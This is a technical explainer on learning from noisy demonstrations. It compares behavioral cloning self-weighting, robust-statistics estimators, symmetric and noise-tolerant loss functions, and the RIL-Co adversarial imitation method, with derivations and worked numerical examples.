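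The location of the first fit can thus matter more than the height of the peaks. In the earlier case, where nine presses in ten are skilled, this location also protects a bell curve from the mistakes. Plain BC centers the curve at 46 with a standard deviation of 12.9, so the mistakes at 10 then get only 0.3 percent of the weight.

### Is forward KL mode-seeking?

Sasaki and Yamashina argue that the first fit is already closer to the skilled action than to the mistake because forward KL is mode-seeking. Ghasemipour and colleagues, whom they cite, instead use "mode-seeking" for reverse KL, which swaps the two distributions. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) likewise finds that BC interpolates between different ways of doing a task, while reverse KL quickly collapses onto a subset of them.

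The pedal example shows this if we compare the wide curve that plain BC fits, centered at 34, with a narrow one that exactly matches the skilled presses at 50. Forward KL is 0.72 for the wide curve and 12.1 for the narrow one, because the narrow curve gives almost no probability to 40 percent of the data. Reverse KL is about 2.1 for the wide curve and 0.51 for the narrow one, because it penalizes the policy for acting where there are few demonstrations but not for leaving out a group of demonstrations. Sasaki and Yamashina are right that the first center lies nearer the skilled presses, but that is simply where the average of a 60–40 mixture falls.

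A short inequality shows why repeated weighting does seek the mode. For any positive x, log x ≤ x − 1. Setting x to the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's shows that whenever a round improves the weighted score, it also raises

Σ p(a|s) π(a|s),

the average likelihood of the demonstrated actions, by at least as much. BC maximizes the average *log*-likelihood, which falls to minus infinity if the policy rules out an action that someone took. The average likelihood has no such penalty. With a 60–40 split it is 0.52 for the BC policy and 0.60 for a policy that always takes the majority action. Training with live weights follows the gradient of this same quantity, which for discrete actions amounts to minimizing a symmetric loss.

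### Why some states count for more

The sum Z_k(s) is also why BCND emphasizes states where demonstrators agree. In their proof, Hu and colleagues show that the weighted loss in each context equals Z_k times the mismatch between the policy and its target, plus a constant. Z_k therefore determines how much each state counts in that round.

Sasaki and Yamashina note that π_old integrates to 1 in every state and can therefore serve as sampling weights. The integral covers all possible actions, but the loss counts only the recorded ones, and their average weight varies from state to state. With discrete actions, this imbalance is moderate and shrinks a little over time. In the second round, the average weight in a state where 95 percent of demonstrators agree is 3.2 times that in a state where they split 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent. By the fifth round, the ratio is 2.6.

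With continuous actions the imbalance can be far larger. Suppose the policy's shared standard deviation is 5. In the second round, the 60–40 state, where plain BC put the center at 34, counts for about one twentieth as much as a state where all presses fall around one value. Its weight would recover if the center got close to 50, but with so little weight on this state, training is unlikely to move the center there if that worsens the fit in other states. Dividing each weight by its state's average would remove the effect, but this is difficult in practice because a recording rarely visits exactly the same continuous state twice.

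### The same weights in robust statistics

Statisticians have long used powers of a model's own density to keep a few bad measurements from spoiling a fit. Ferrari and Yang (2010), in *Maximum Lq-likelihood estimation*, connect their version with earlier work by Windham and by Basu and colleagues, whose aim was robustness. Basu's approach minimizes what statisticians call the density power divergence. As *Density Power Downweighting and Robust Inference* (2019) presents it, the fitted density f must satisfy

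average over the data of u(x) f(x)^β − ∫ u(x) f(x)^(1+β) dx = 0,

where u is the gradient of log f with respect to the model's parameters and β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the weighting. At β = 0 this is maximum likelihood, the principle behind BC. At β = 1 the weight is the density itself, as in BCND.

In the 1994 conference paper *Minimum L2 and Robust Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Hjort (2026) obtains the β = 1 case by minimizing the squared difference between the model and the true density. He shows that an outlier's influence usually falls to zero as it moves away from the bulk of the data. For a normal distribution, a point's pull on the center is its distance times its weight. In units of the standard deviation, this pull is 0.61 at a distance of one and 0.03 at a distance of three, compared with 1 and 3 under maximum likelihood. However, on clean, normally distributed data, the estimated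 mean has 54 percent more variance than the ordinary average.

BCND differs from these methods because it omits the second term of the equation. *Robustified Gaussian quasi-likelihood inference for volatility* (2025) explains that this term compensates for the bias that weighting introduces. If the data come from the model, the corrected method recovers the true distribution. For a fully flexible policy, this means the correction undoes all the sharpening, because the squared difference is smallest when the policy equals p(a|s), the plain BC answer. Robust statistics can reject outliers because it assumes a restricted model that they do not fit. A flexible policy can fit them, so without the bias it would not favor the majority.

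*Projection Theorems and Estimating Equations for Power-Law Models* (2019) describes a variant by Jones and colleagues that also rescales the weights. Rescaling removes the dependence on the overall size of the densities. BCND handles this dependence by adjusting its learning rate.

Ferrari and Yang leave out the correction too, but their weight is f^(1−q), which is weaker than f itself when q is between 0 and 1. They replace the logarithm in the likelihood with

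L_q(u) = (u^(1−q) − 1) / (1 − q),

which approaches log u as q approaches 1. If the model family contains the sharpened distribution, the fit converges to the true density raised to the power 1/q. Partial weights therefore have a limit short of the mode. With q = 0.5 a 60–40 split settles at 69–31, and q = 0.2 gives the same result as five rounds of BCND. At q = 0 the weight is f, and the power is infinite. Ferrari and Yang regard the sharpening as a bias worth accepting in small samples, and they let q approach 1 as the data grow so that it disappears. For imitation from noisy demonstrations, the sharpening is the purpose.

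Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021), in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*, applied this loss to behavioral cloning through Tsallis statistics, a branch of physics that uses the same modified logarithm. Their method multiplies each example's gradient by π(a|s)^(1−q). This weight comes from the current policy as it trains, so the method needs no second policy or ensemble. They assume that bad examples are few.

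Kobayashi and Enomoto tested the method on an electric wheelchair steered from camera images. One driver recorded 90 runs around a course with a stop sign, and the 82 training runs included two in which the driver deliberately zigzagged or failed to stop. Plain BC steered unsteadily and crossed the stop line. With q = 0.8, the wheelchair drove smoothly and stopped at the line. Values of q from 0.7 to 0.9 scored about as well as BC or slightly better on held-out data, while much smaller values scored extremely poorly. They attribute the poor scores to the method treating most of the data as noise and fitting the few examples left.

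Sharpening probably contributed little to the success at q = 0.8. A flexible policy would raise p(a|s) only to the power 1.25, which turns a 60–40 split into 62–38. But the wheelchair's policy was a bell curve, a restricted model that cannot fit rare, distant examples along with everything else. Statisticians designed these weights for that kind of contamination, which here was two bad runs among 82.

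## Symmetric losses and their tolerance of wrong labels

Researchers in image classification arrived at the same weights while studying which loss functions lead to the same classifier even when people mislabel some training pictures. A policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions is also a classifier, with the state as its input and the recorded action as its label. Results on wrong labels therefore apply to live self-weighting when actions are discrete.

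### The symmetric condition

With two classes, a classifier can express its prediction as a single score z, positive for the first class and negative for the second. The loss is ℓ(z) if the label is the first class and ℓ(−z) if it is the second. The loss is symmetric if

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = c for every z,

where c is a constant. The table shows this sum for the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^z), the unhinged loss 1 − z and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)).

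| Score z | Sigmoid | Unhinged | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.12 + 0.88 = 1 | −1 + 3 = 2 | 0.13 + 2.13 = 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.007 + 0.993 = 1 | −4 + 6 = 2 | 0.007 + 5.007 = 5.01 |

The first two losses are symmetric, but the logistic loss is not. Behavioral cloning minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which is the logistic loss when the policy chooses between two actions.

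Convex losses are popular because they make simple models easy to train, but *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) shows that none of the standard ones is symmetric. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proves that the unhinged loss is the only symmetric convex loss, up to scaling and shifting. The symmetry condition forces a convex loss to be concave as well, so it has to be a straight line.

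For K classes, the losses of all K possible labels must add up to a constant:

L(f, 1) + L(f, 2) + … + L(f, K) = C for every prediction f.

Mean absolute error (MAE) satisfies this condition. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and a target that is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. If the labeled class has probability π, the loss is 2 − 2π. For the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the three possible labels have losses of 0.6, 1.6 and 1.8, which add up to 4. For (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the losses are 0.04, 1.98 and 1.98, which also add up to 4. With cross-entropy, the general name for −log π, the losses add up to 4.27 for the first prediction and 9.23 for the second.

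### Why uniform noise cancels out

The *risk* R(f) of a classifier is its expected loss when all labels are correct. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability η, the noise rate, and that every wrong label is equally likely. If the correct label of an example has loss L, the K − 1 wrong labels have a total loss of C − L. The expected loss on the noisy label is therefore

(1 − η) L + η (C − L) / (K − 1).

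Averaging over all examples and collecting terms gives the noisy risk:

R_η(f) = ηC / (K − 1) + (1 − ηK / (K − 1)) R(f).

The noisy risk is a linear function of R(f). If its slope is positive, the classifier with the lowest clean risk also has the lowest noisy risk. For example, with ten classes, MAE and a noise rate of 0.6, the noisy risk is 1.2 + R(f)/3. Two classifiers with clean risks of 0.3 and 0.6 have noisy risks of 1.3 and 1.4, so they stay in the same order.

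Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, gave the two-class version of this proof for the 0–1 loss, which counts errors. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to any symmetric loss and any number of classes.

The slope is positive while η is below (K − 1)/K, the noise rate at which the correct label stops being the most common. For ten classes, this limit is 90 percent. At a noise rate of 80 percent, the correct label still appears 20 percent of the time, against 8.9 percent for each wrong one.

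Cross-entropy is not guaranteed to tolerate wrong labels because its sum over all possible labels varies with the prediction. Uniform noise adds a multiple of that sum to the risk. The sum is smallest when every label gets equal probability, so training on noisy labels pushes the model toward less confident predictions. For a flexible model with unlimited data, the only effect is that the learned probabilities match those of the noisy labels. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that such a model tolerates uniform noise under any loss whose minimizer ranks the most probable class first, including cross-entropy. In imitation learning, the equivalent is a cloned policy that always takes its most probable action.

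A symmetric loss can therefore help in two situations, the first of which is when the model is restricted. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite Long and Servedio's theorem that for every loss in a large convex family, which includes the logistic loss, there are data on which any amount of uniform noise reduces a linear classifier to random guessing. Van Rooyen and colleagues also prove that only a symmetric loss ranks all classifiers, including randomized ones, in the same order on noisy data as on clean data.

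The other situation arises when the data are limited and the network is large enough to memorize individual wrong labels. Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after changing 60 percent of the labels at random. Networks trained with cross-entropy reached 58.9 percent accuracy on clean test digits, while those trained with MAE reached 98.0 percent. Without noise, both exceeded 99 percent.

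### When the noise is not uniform

If the noise rate η_x depends on the input x, but the wrong labels are still equally likely, each input has its own slope, 1 − Kη_x/(K − 1). The noisy risk is then a weighted sum of clean losses in which noisier inputs get less weight. If some available classifier has zero loss on every input, it still has the lowest noisy risk. Otherwise, the noise can change which errors add least to the risk.

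Manwani and Sastry give an example with sixteen points whose true boundary is curved, but the classifier can only draw a straight line. The best line misclassifies two points. They then give three points a noise rate of 0.4 and one of the two misclassified points a rate of 0.125. An error on any of the three noisiest points now adds so little to the noisy risk that the risk is lower for a line with four errors than for the line with two.

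Ghosh and colleagues bound the effect of this kind of noise when no classifier can reach zero loss. If the lowest achievable clean risk is ρ, the classifier that minimizes the noisy risk has a clean risk of at most ρ / (1 − Kη_max/(K − 1)), where K is the number of classes and η_max is the highest noise rate at any input. With ten classes, the bound is 3ρ when η_max is 0.6 and 9ρ when it is 0.8.

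In class-dependent noise, some wrong labels are more likely than others, as when people often mistake cats for dogs but never for trucks. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a symmetric loss tolerates such noise under three conditions:

- some available classifier has zero clean risk
- the loss lies between 0 and C/(K − 1) for every label, which is true of MAE
- for each class, the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one

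They call the first condition restrictive but found MAE robust even when they could not tell whether it held. On MNIST with randomly generated class-dependent noise, MAE reached 97.1 percent accuracy, compared with 57.8 percent for cross-entropy.

Manwani and Sastry argue that the zero-risk condition is not very restrictive. The noise-free dataset is imaginary, so we can define its labels as those the best possible classifier would assign. This is often reasonable for pictures, but for demonstrations it would define the most common action as the skilled one, which we cannot assume.

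The proofs also assume that noise leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. This holds for mislabeled pictures, but in a demonstration a driver's mistake changes the states that follow. The theorems still apply if we take the recorded states as given and treat the skilled action in each as the correct label. In states that only unskilled drivers reached, however, the skilled action may never appear, and the noise rate there is then 100 percent.

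### The loss behind live weights

Live self-weighting multiplies the gradient of each demonstration's log-likelihood by the policy's current probability for the action. Since the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, the weight cancels the division:

π(a|s) · ∇ log π(a|s) = ∇ π(a|s).

Training with live weights therefore minimizes 1 − π(a|s), which is half the MAE. This loss always sums to K − 1 over the K actions, so it is symmetric.

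Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, start from ∇π and describe MAE as treating every example equally, while cross-entropy multiplies each example's gradient by 1/π and so emphasizes difficult examples. Relative to the cross-entropy gradient, MAE weights each example by π.

The identity holds only if the software treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Differentiating the whole product π log π gives (1 + log π) ∇π, which has the wrong sign whenever π is below 0.37. Training would then make unlikely demonstrated actions less likely instead of more likely.

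In a given state, the expected loss is

1 − Σ p(a|s) π(a|s), summed over actions.

This average loss is linear in the policy's probabilities, so minimizing it puts all the probability on the mode, the action with the largest p(a|s). An appendix to Ghosh and colleagues' paper instead gives π = p as the minimizer for MAE. That policy minimizes the distance between π and p, not the average loss over individual labels.

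Tolerating wrong labels thus means recovering the most common demonstrated action, which helps only if that action is the skilled one. Even with clean data, the policy that minimizes the loss is not always the skilled policy. If skilled drivers pass an obstacle on the left 55 percent of the time and on the right 45 percent, training with live weights converges to always passing on the left. This is harmless when driving but would lose at poker, where good players have to be unpredictable.

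The identity also holds for densities when actions are continuous, but on a finite dataset a policy can then raise the average density without limit by narrowing its distribution around a single recorded action. Log-likelihood prevents this because it falls toward minus infinity for the other recorded actions in that state, whereas under live weights those actions contribute nothing. Continuous policies therefore need a minimum width or some other safeguard.

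### Slow learning on unlikely examples

The proofs describe the minimizer of the risk but do not show that training will find it. Finding it can be difficult because the symmetric loss 1 − π has a small gradient when π is small. The gradient with respect to the demonstrated action's score (the network's output before conversion to probabilities) has size π(1 − π) for this loss and 1 − π for cross-entropy. An untrained network with 100 classes gives each class a probability of about 0.01, so the gradient is about 0.0099 for the symmetric loss and 0.99 for cross-entropy.

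Conflicting labels make this worse. Suppose a policy with two actions starts with a probability of 0.01 for the action that 60 percent of demonstrators chose. Averaged over the demonstrations, the cross-entropy gradient on that action's score has a magnitude of 0.59. The gradient under live weighting has the same direction but a magnitude of only 0.002, because the contributions from the two groups of demonstrators nearly cancel.

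An example can have a low likelihood because it is a mistake or because the model has not learned it yet, and it gets the same weight either way. Consistent with this, *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that in language-model fine-tuning, the loss 1 − π worked better than log-likelihood when the model already knew the subject well and worse when it did not.

Zhang and Sabuncu measured the delay on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with all labels correct. Cross-entropy reached 39.92 percent test accuracy after seven passes through the data. MAE never exceeded 38.29 percent in 2,000 passes. Despite its guarantee, MAE also did worse than cross-entropy on this dataset at every noise rate they tried.

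A higher learning rate does not fix this. In *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) multiplied MAE by various constants, which has a similar effect, but training still failed to converge on CIFAR-100 with 60 percent noise. A constant scales all gradients equally, so the gradients from unlikely examples stay just as small relative to those from likely ones.

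### Generalized cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu's remedy is a loss between the two:

L_q = (1 − π^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1.

The loss (1 − π^q)/q, where π is the learner's likelihood for an example, becomes cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and equals 1 − π at q = 1. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by π^q. At the usual setting of q = 0.7, an example with likelihood 0.01 has a weight of 0.04, compared with 0.01 at q = 1.

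This loss is Ferrari and Yang's modified likelihood, as Zhang and Sabuncu point out, but with q and 1 − q exchanged. The wheelchair experiment's setting of 0.8 corresponds to 0.2 here, so q = 0.7 weights much more strongly. A flexible policy trained at q = 0.7 raises p(a|s) to the power 1/0.3, or 3.3, which turns a 60–40 split into 79–21.

The loss is only approximately symmetric, because its sum over labels varies with the prediction. For ten classes and q = 0.7, the sum lies between 11.4 and 12.9. Zhang and Sabuncu use this range to bound how far the clean-label risk of the noisy-label minimizer can exceed the lowest possible, and the bound tightens as q approaches 1.

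On CIFAR-100 with 60 percent uniform noise, generalized cross-entropy reached 53.2 percent accuracy, compared with 37.4 for cross-entropy and 7.7 for MAE. It did less well under class-dependent noise. On the ten-class CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sabuncu relabeled 40 percent of trucks as automobiles and 40 percent of deer as horses, and made similar changes to three other classes. Generalized cross-entropy reached 76.7 percent and plain cross-entropy 80.1. They suspect that the networks gave wrong labels high confidence because the classes were similar. The loss would then give those labels large weights instead of small ones.

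A truncated version of the loss did better in that test, at 82.3 percent. It ignores every example whose label has a probability below 0.5. Nearly all examples would fall below that threshold at the start, so Zhang and Sabuncu first train on the whole dataset for 40 passes. They then select examples with a saved copy of the network and repeat the selection every ten passes. The procedure resembles BCND with frozen weights of 0 or 1.

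### Normalized and active-passive losses

Ma and colleagues noticed that any positive loss becomes symmetric if we divide it by its own sum over all labels:

L_norm(f, y) = L(f, y) / Σ L(f, k), summed over the K labels.

The normalized losses always add up to 1. Normalized cross-entropy did not overfit the noisy labels in their tests, but on CIFAR-100 with 60 percent noise it was less accurate than ordinary cross-entropy. The reason is that the loss can fall without any improvement on the labeled class. If the labeled class has probability 0.2 and two other classes have 0.4 each, the normalized loss is 0.47. Changing the other two to 0.799 and 0.001 cuts it to 0.18, although the network has only become more confident in a wrong answer. (Ma and colleagues say that the denominator is largest when the other classes share their probability equally. It is in fact smallest then, but their explanation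 of the underfitting does not depend on this.)

Their solution is to add two symmetric losses, since the sum is symmetric too. They call a loss *active* if its formula contains only a term for the labeled class, as in cross-entropy, and *passive* if it also contains terms that push down other classes, as in MAE. An active-passive loss is a weighted sum of one of each, for example

α · (normalized cross-entropy) + β · MAE,

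where α and β are positive constants chosen by the user (α is not the expert share here). Another version replaces MAE with reverse cross-entropy, which is just a multiple of MAE. In terms of self-weighting, both versions add a second loss to training with live weights.

The distinction between active and passive losses depends partly on notation. Ma and colleagues classify generalized cross-entropy as active, yet at q = 1 it equals half the MAE, which they classify as passive. A more direct explanation for the benefit may be that normalized cross-entropy has a much larger gradient than MAE on very unlikely labels. With 100 classes, a label probability of 0.0001 and the remaining probability spread evenly, its gradient with respect to the label's score is about ten times that of MAE.

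With 40 percent uniform noise on CIFAR-10, plain cross-entropy reached 60.3 percent accuracy, and normalized plus reverse cross-entropy reached 86.0 percent. With 40 percent class-dependent noise, the gain was smaller, from 75.0 to 79.6 percent. Part of the difference is that this noise affects only five of the ten classes, so it reduced plain cross-entropy's accuracy less.

### Recent results

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, show that subtracting any loss's average over all labels, which does not depend on the given label, leaves a symmetric loss. Applied to cross-entropy, this produces a many-class version of the unhinged loss, which is the average of all scores minus the score of the labeled class. This loss is linear in the scores, so its gradient does not shrink for unlikely examples. But it has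 no lower bound, so minimizing it would make the scores grow without limit. To prevent this, they rescale the scores to a fixed length.

Their α-MAE loss mixes this with MAE. They compared it with the older losses on CIFAR-100 and tuned each loss on data with 80 percent uniform noise. The table gives test accuracy in percent. In the class-dependent case, 40 percent of the examples in each class are labeled as one similar class.

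| Loss | No noise | 60% uniform | 40% class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.3 | 29.0 | 45.5 |
| MAE | 16.7 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 61.4 | 46.3 | 40.2 |
| Normalized + reverse cross-entropy | 68.2 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| α-MAE | 74.0 | 56.4 | 42.0 |

α-MAE nearly removes MAE's underfitting and almost doubles the accuracy of cross-entropy under uniform noise. Under class-dependent noise, plain cross-entropy was the best loss in the table, even though the correct label was still the most common in every class, by 60 to 40.

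That ranking also depended on how the learning rate fell during training. Lemire Paquin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a constant rate and a single cut near the end. Under class-dependent noise, α-MAE then rose from 42.0 to 65.0 percent, while cross-entropy rose only from 45.5 to 49.1. The theory allows for the better result but does not predict which schedule will produce it. Anyone who tries live weights on demonstrations with repeated mistakes should probably vary the schedule before concluding that the loss is at fault.

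Other researchers have relaxed the symmetric condition. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no condition with a number, the variation ratio, which reaches its minimum of 1 for symmetric losses. A smaller ratio means more robustness. The paper derives bounds on the excess risk under uniform, class-dependent and input-dependent noise. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) describes symmetric losses as a special case of a broader family called asymmetric losses, which tolerate noise when clean labels dominate.

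These generalizations make training easier, but they still require the correct label to be the most common. No choice of loss can remove that requirement, because the recorded actions alone do not show which behavior is skilled. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, which applies the two-class condition to a discriminator, also assumes that more than half of the data comes from experts.

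## Adversarial imitation with a symmetric loss: RIL-Co

GAIL's discriminator is a two-class classifier that treats every demonstration as an example of good behavior, so many of its training labels are wrong when skilled and unskilled demonstrations are pooled. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama addressed this in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* by training the classifier with a symmetric loss. Their method, Robust Imitation Learning with Co-pseudo-labeling (RIL-Co), needs neither labeled demonstrations nor an estimate of the expert share α.

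### The two classes

Write x for a state-action pair. The demonstrations again follow the mixture of expert and non-expert behavior,

ρ_demo = α ρ_E + (1 − α) ρ_N, with α above one half.

A classifier gives x a score g(x), positive for expert and negative for non-expert. If its positive examples come from a distribution P and its negative examples from Q, its *balanced risk* is

R(g; P, Q) = ½ E_P[ℓ(g(x))] + ½ E_Q[ℓ(−g(x))].

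The risk is balanced because each class has half the weight, however many examples it contains.

If somebody had sorted the demonstrations, P would be ρ_E and Q would be ρ_N, which gives the clean risk. RIL-Co has to use a noisy version. Its positive examples are all the demonstrations, so P = ρ_demo, and its negative examples come from two sources:

Q = λ ρ_N + (1 − λ) ρ_learner.

The first source is the non-expert demonstrations, which are not labeled as such. RIL-Co approximates this source with pseudo-labels. It trains two classifiers on separate parts of the data, and each picks out probable non-expert pairs for the other. The second source is the learner's own behavior, as in GAIL.

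The classifiers minimize the noisy risk, and the policy is trained to raise it. The policy affects the risk only through ρ_learner, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the policy with the reward ℓ(−g(x)), which is high wherever the classifier scores the learner's behavior as expert. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama use an active-passive loss, the average of the sigmoid loss and a normalized logistic loss. With this loss, the reward is 0.09 at a score of −2, 0.5 at zero and 0.91 at 2, and never exceeds 1.

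### Why the noise cancels out

The central result, Lemma 1, relates the noisy risk to the clean one. It rests on an assumption about the learner, namely that its behavior is also a mixture of the same two components:

ρ_learner = κ ρ_E + (1 − κ) ρ_N, with κ between 0 and 1.

Here κ is the fraction of the learner's behavior that is expert. Substituting this into Q shows that a fraction b = κ(1 − λ) of the negative examples is really expert behavior and the remaining 1 − b is non-expert.

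Now let A be the classifier's average loss on expert pairs with the correct label, and B its average loss on non-expert pairs with the correct label. The clean risk is (A + B)/2. For a symmetric loss, the losses on the two possible labels add up to a constant c, so the average loss with the wrong label is c − A for expert pairs and c − B for non-expert pairs. The rest is bookkeeping:

1. The positive class contains a share α of expert pairs with the correct label and a share 1 − α of non-expert pairs with the wrong one. Its average loss is αA + (1 − α)(c − B).
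2. The negative class contains a share b of expert pairs with the wrong label and a share 1 − b of non-expert pairs with the correct one. Its average loss is b(c − A) + (1 − b)B.
3. In the sum of the two, A has the coefficient α − b. B has the coefficient −(1 − α) + (1 − b), which is also α − b. The constant c has the coefficient 1 − α + b.
4. Halving the sum gives the noisy risk: (α − b)(A + B)/2 + (1 − α + b)c/2.

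Writing b out in full,

R_noisy = (α − κ(1 − λ)) · R_clean + (1 − α + κ(1 − λ)) · c/2.

As long as the factor in front of R_clean is positive, the classifier with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk. With α = 0.7, κ = 0.4, λ = 0.5 and c = 1, the factor is 0.5 and the constant is 0.25, so two classifiers with clean risks of 0.1 and 0.3 have noisy risks of 0.30 and 0.40. The classifier learns to separate experts from non-experts even though 30 percent of its positive examples and 20 percent of its negative ones are mislabeled.

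The two error rates in this example differ, so the proof for uniform noise does not cover it. The argument follows *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019), which studies classifiers trained on two contaminated sets. If true positives make up a share π of one set and π′ of the other, the factor is π − π′, and neither share has to be known. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) applies symmetric losses to human preferences, where the noisy label records which of two outputs a person preferred.

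Charoenphakdee and colleagues also worked out what happens with other losses. The constant is then replaced by a term that depends on the classifier:

½ · { b · E_E[ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g)] + (1 − α) · E_N[ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g)] },

where the first average runs over expert pairs and the second over non-expert pairs. As under uniform noise, the logistic loss makes this term a penalty on confident scores.

The penalty matters most when the learner is nearly as good as the expert. Suppose α = 0.57, λ = 0.5 and κ = 1, and no pair occurs in both expert and non-expert behavior. A flexible classifier with the logistic loss then gives expert pairs a score of only 0.13 and non-expert pairs −0.15. This ranking is correct, but the rewards ℓ(−g) are 0.76 and 0.62, so the learner gains little by choosing the expert action. With the sigmoid loss, the scores move apart without limit and the rewards approach 1 and 0, which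 gives the learner a clear signal.

### From the classifier to the expert's policy

Theorem 1 states that, given the best classifier, the policy that maximizes the risk is the expert's. The proof needs only the quantities already defined. Under the mixture assumption, the learner's average reward is

κ(c − A) + (1 − κ)B = B + κ(c − A − B) = B + κ(c − 2 R_clean).

A classifier that scores everything zero has a clean risk of c/2. The best classifier has a lower clean risk whenever it can tell expert from non-expert behavior, and in that case the bracket is positive. The learner can then raise its reward only by raising κ, and at κ = 1 it behaves exactly as the expert does.

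As long as the factor stays positive, the best classifier also stays the same throughout training, unlike the best discriminator in GAIL. Changes in the policy alter only the factor and the constant.

RIL-Co depends on the mixture assumption, which is strong. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama justify it by arguing that a randomly initialized policy usually behaves much like a non-expert, so κ starts near zero and rises as the policy improves. But a policy can improve without being a mixture. Suppose skilled drivers brake forty metres before the stop line and the others brake at twenty. A mixture would brake at forty metres on some approaches and at twenty on the rest, so a learner that always brakes at thirty does not fit the formula for any κ. The initial policy may not fit either, because a simulated robot under a random policy may fall over at once, which happened with neither kind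 of demonstrator.

The theorem fails without the assumption. A flexible classifier trained with the sigmoid loss gives a reward close to 1 to state-action pairs that are more common in expert behavior than in non-expert behavior, and close to 0 to the rest. If that classifier is held fixed, a policy that could repeat one high-reward pair forever would earn at least as much as the expert. Pan and colleagues note that the reward in their own method can also favor policies that concentrate on a few highly rated pairs, and they add an explicit condition to exclude such policies.

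In practice, RIL-Co has some protection because the classifiers keep training on the learner's behavior. If the learner repeats a pair often enough, the pair becomes more common in the negative examples than in the positive ones, and its score turns negative. With α = 0.57 and λ = 0.5, and again assuming no overlap between expert and non-expert behavior, this happens once the learner produces the pair more than 1.14 times as often as the expert.

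### Why λ is one half

The factor α − κ(1 − λ) shrinks as the learner improves. It is smallest at κ = 1, where it equals α + λ − 1, so it stays positive throughout training if λ is greater than 1 − α. The user does not know α, but if α is above 0.5, any λ of at least 0.5 is large enough. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama choose 0.5, the smallest such value, because a larger λ would give the pseudo-labels more influence than the learner's behavior, whose labels are real. They say that tuning λ might improve the results.

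With λ = 0, RIL-Co uses no pseudo-labels and becomes a version of GAIL. The logistic loss gives the original GAIL, and the unhinged loss gives a variant that minimizes the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama conjecture that such variants are not robust even with a symmetric loss, because the factor is then not guaranteed to be positive.

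With λ = 0, the factor is α − κ, and the learner settles at κ = α, the mixture that GAIL matches in any case. While κ is below α, the classifier favors expert behavior and the learner improves. If κ rises above α, the learner's behavior contains a larger share of expert pairs than the demonstrations do, so the classifier starts to treat expert behavior as typical of the learner, and the reward pushes the learner back. A symmetric loss prevents wrong labels from distorting the comparison between demonstrations and learner, but it is the non-expert examples in the negative class that change what the learner is compared with.

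For other values of λ, the factor reaches zero at κ = α/(1 − λ). The table gives the resulting expert part of the learner's behavior, assuming the pseudo-labels are correct.

| Expert share of the data | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| 57% | 57% | 76% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

A second argument for λ = 0.5 concerns wrong pseudo-labels. Suppose the classifiers start with the labels reversed, so that the supposed non-expert examples all come from experts, while the learner still behaves like a non-expert (κ = 0). The negative class then has an expert share of λ, and the factor is α − λ. If λ is below α, the next classifier will score expert behavior higher and correct the error. The earlier condition requires λ to be above 1 − α. If we know only that α exceeds 0.5, then λ = 0.5 is the only value sure to satisfy both conditions.

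The algorithm departs from this theory by using the most obvious non-expert pairs instead of the random sample from ρ_N that the lemma requires. For each update, it draws 640 demonstrated pairs and keeps up to 128 of those that score below zero, starting with the lowest. These pairs share half the weight of the negative class, and 640 pairs of the learner's own behavior share the other half. Each pseudo-labeled pair therefore counts at least five times as much as a pair from the learner, so a few wrong pseudo-labels can do considerable harm.

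### When experts are the minority

Suppose 30 percent of the data comes from experts and λ = 0.5. The factor is then 0.3 − 0.5κ, which is positive at the start of training and turns negative once κ exceeds 0.6. Beyond that point, the classifier with the lowest noisy risk has the highest clean risk. It scores non-expert behavior as expert, which reverses the learner's reward.

If the pseudo-labels stayed correct, this would only hold the learner at κ = 0.6, still twice the expert share of the demonstrations. But the classifiers produce the pseudo-labels, so when their preference reverses, the pseudo-labels reverse too. RIL-Co then puts expert demonstrations into the negative class, which at κ = 0.7 changes the factor from −0.05 to −0.55. The learner gets more reward for non-expert behavior, so κ falls. Even at κ = 0 the factor is −0.2, so the preference never switches back, and the learner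 ends up copying the non-experts.

A larger λ would not solve this. With λ = 0.8 the factor stays positive at every κ as long as the pseudo-labels are correct. If they are wrong, it is −0.5 at κ = 0 and lower for a better learner. Both outcomes would then be self-reinforcing, and the result would depend on which one the classifiers happened to favor early in training.

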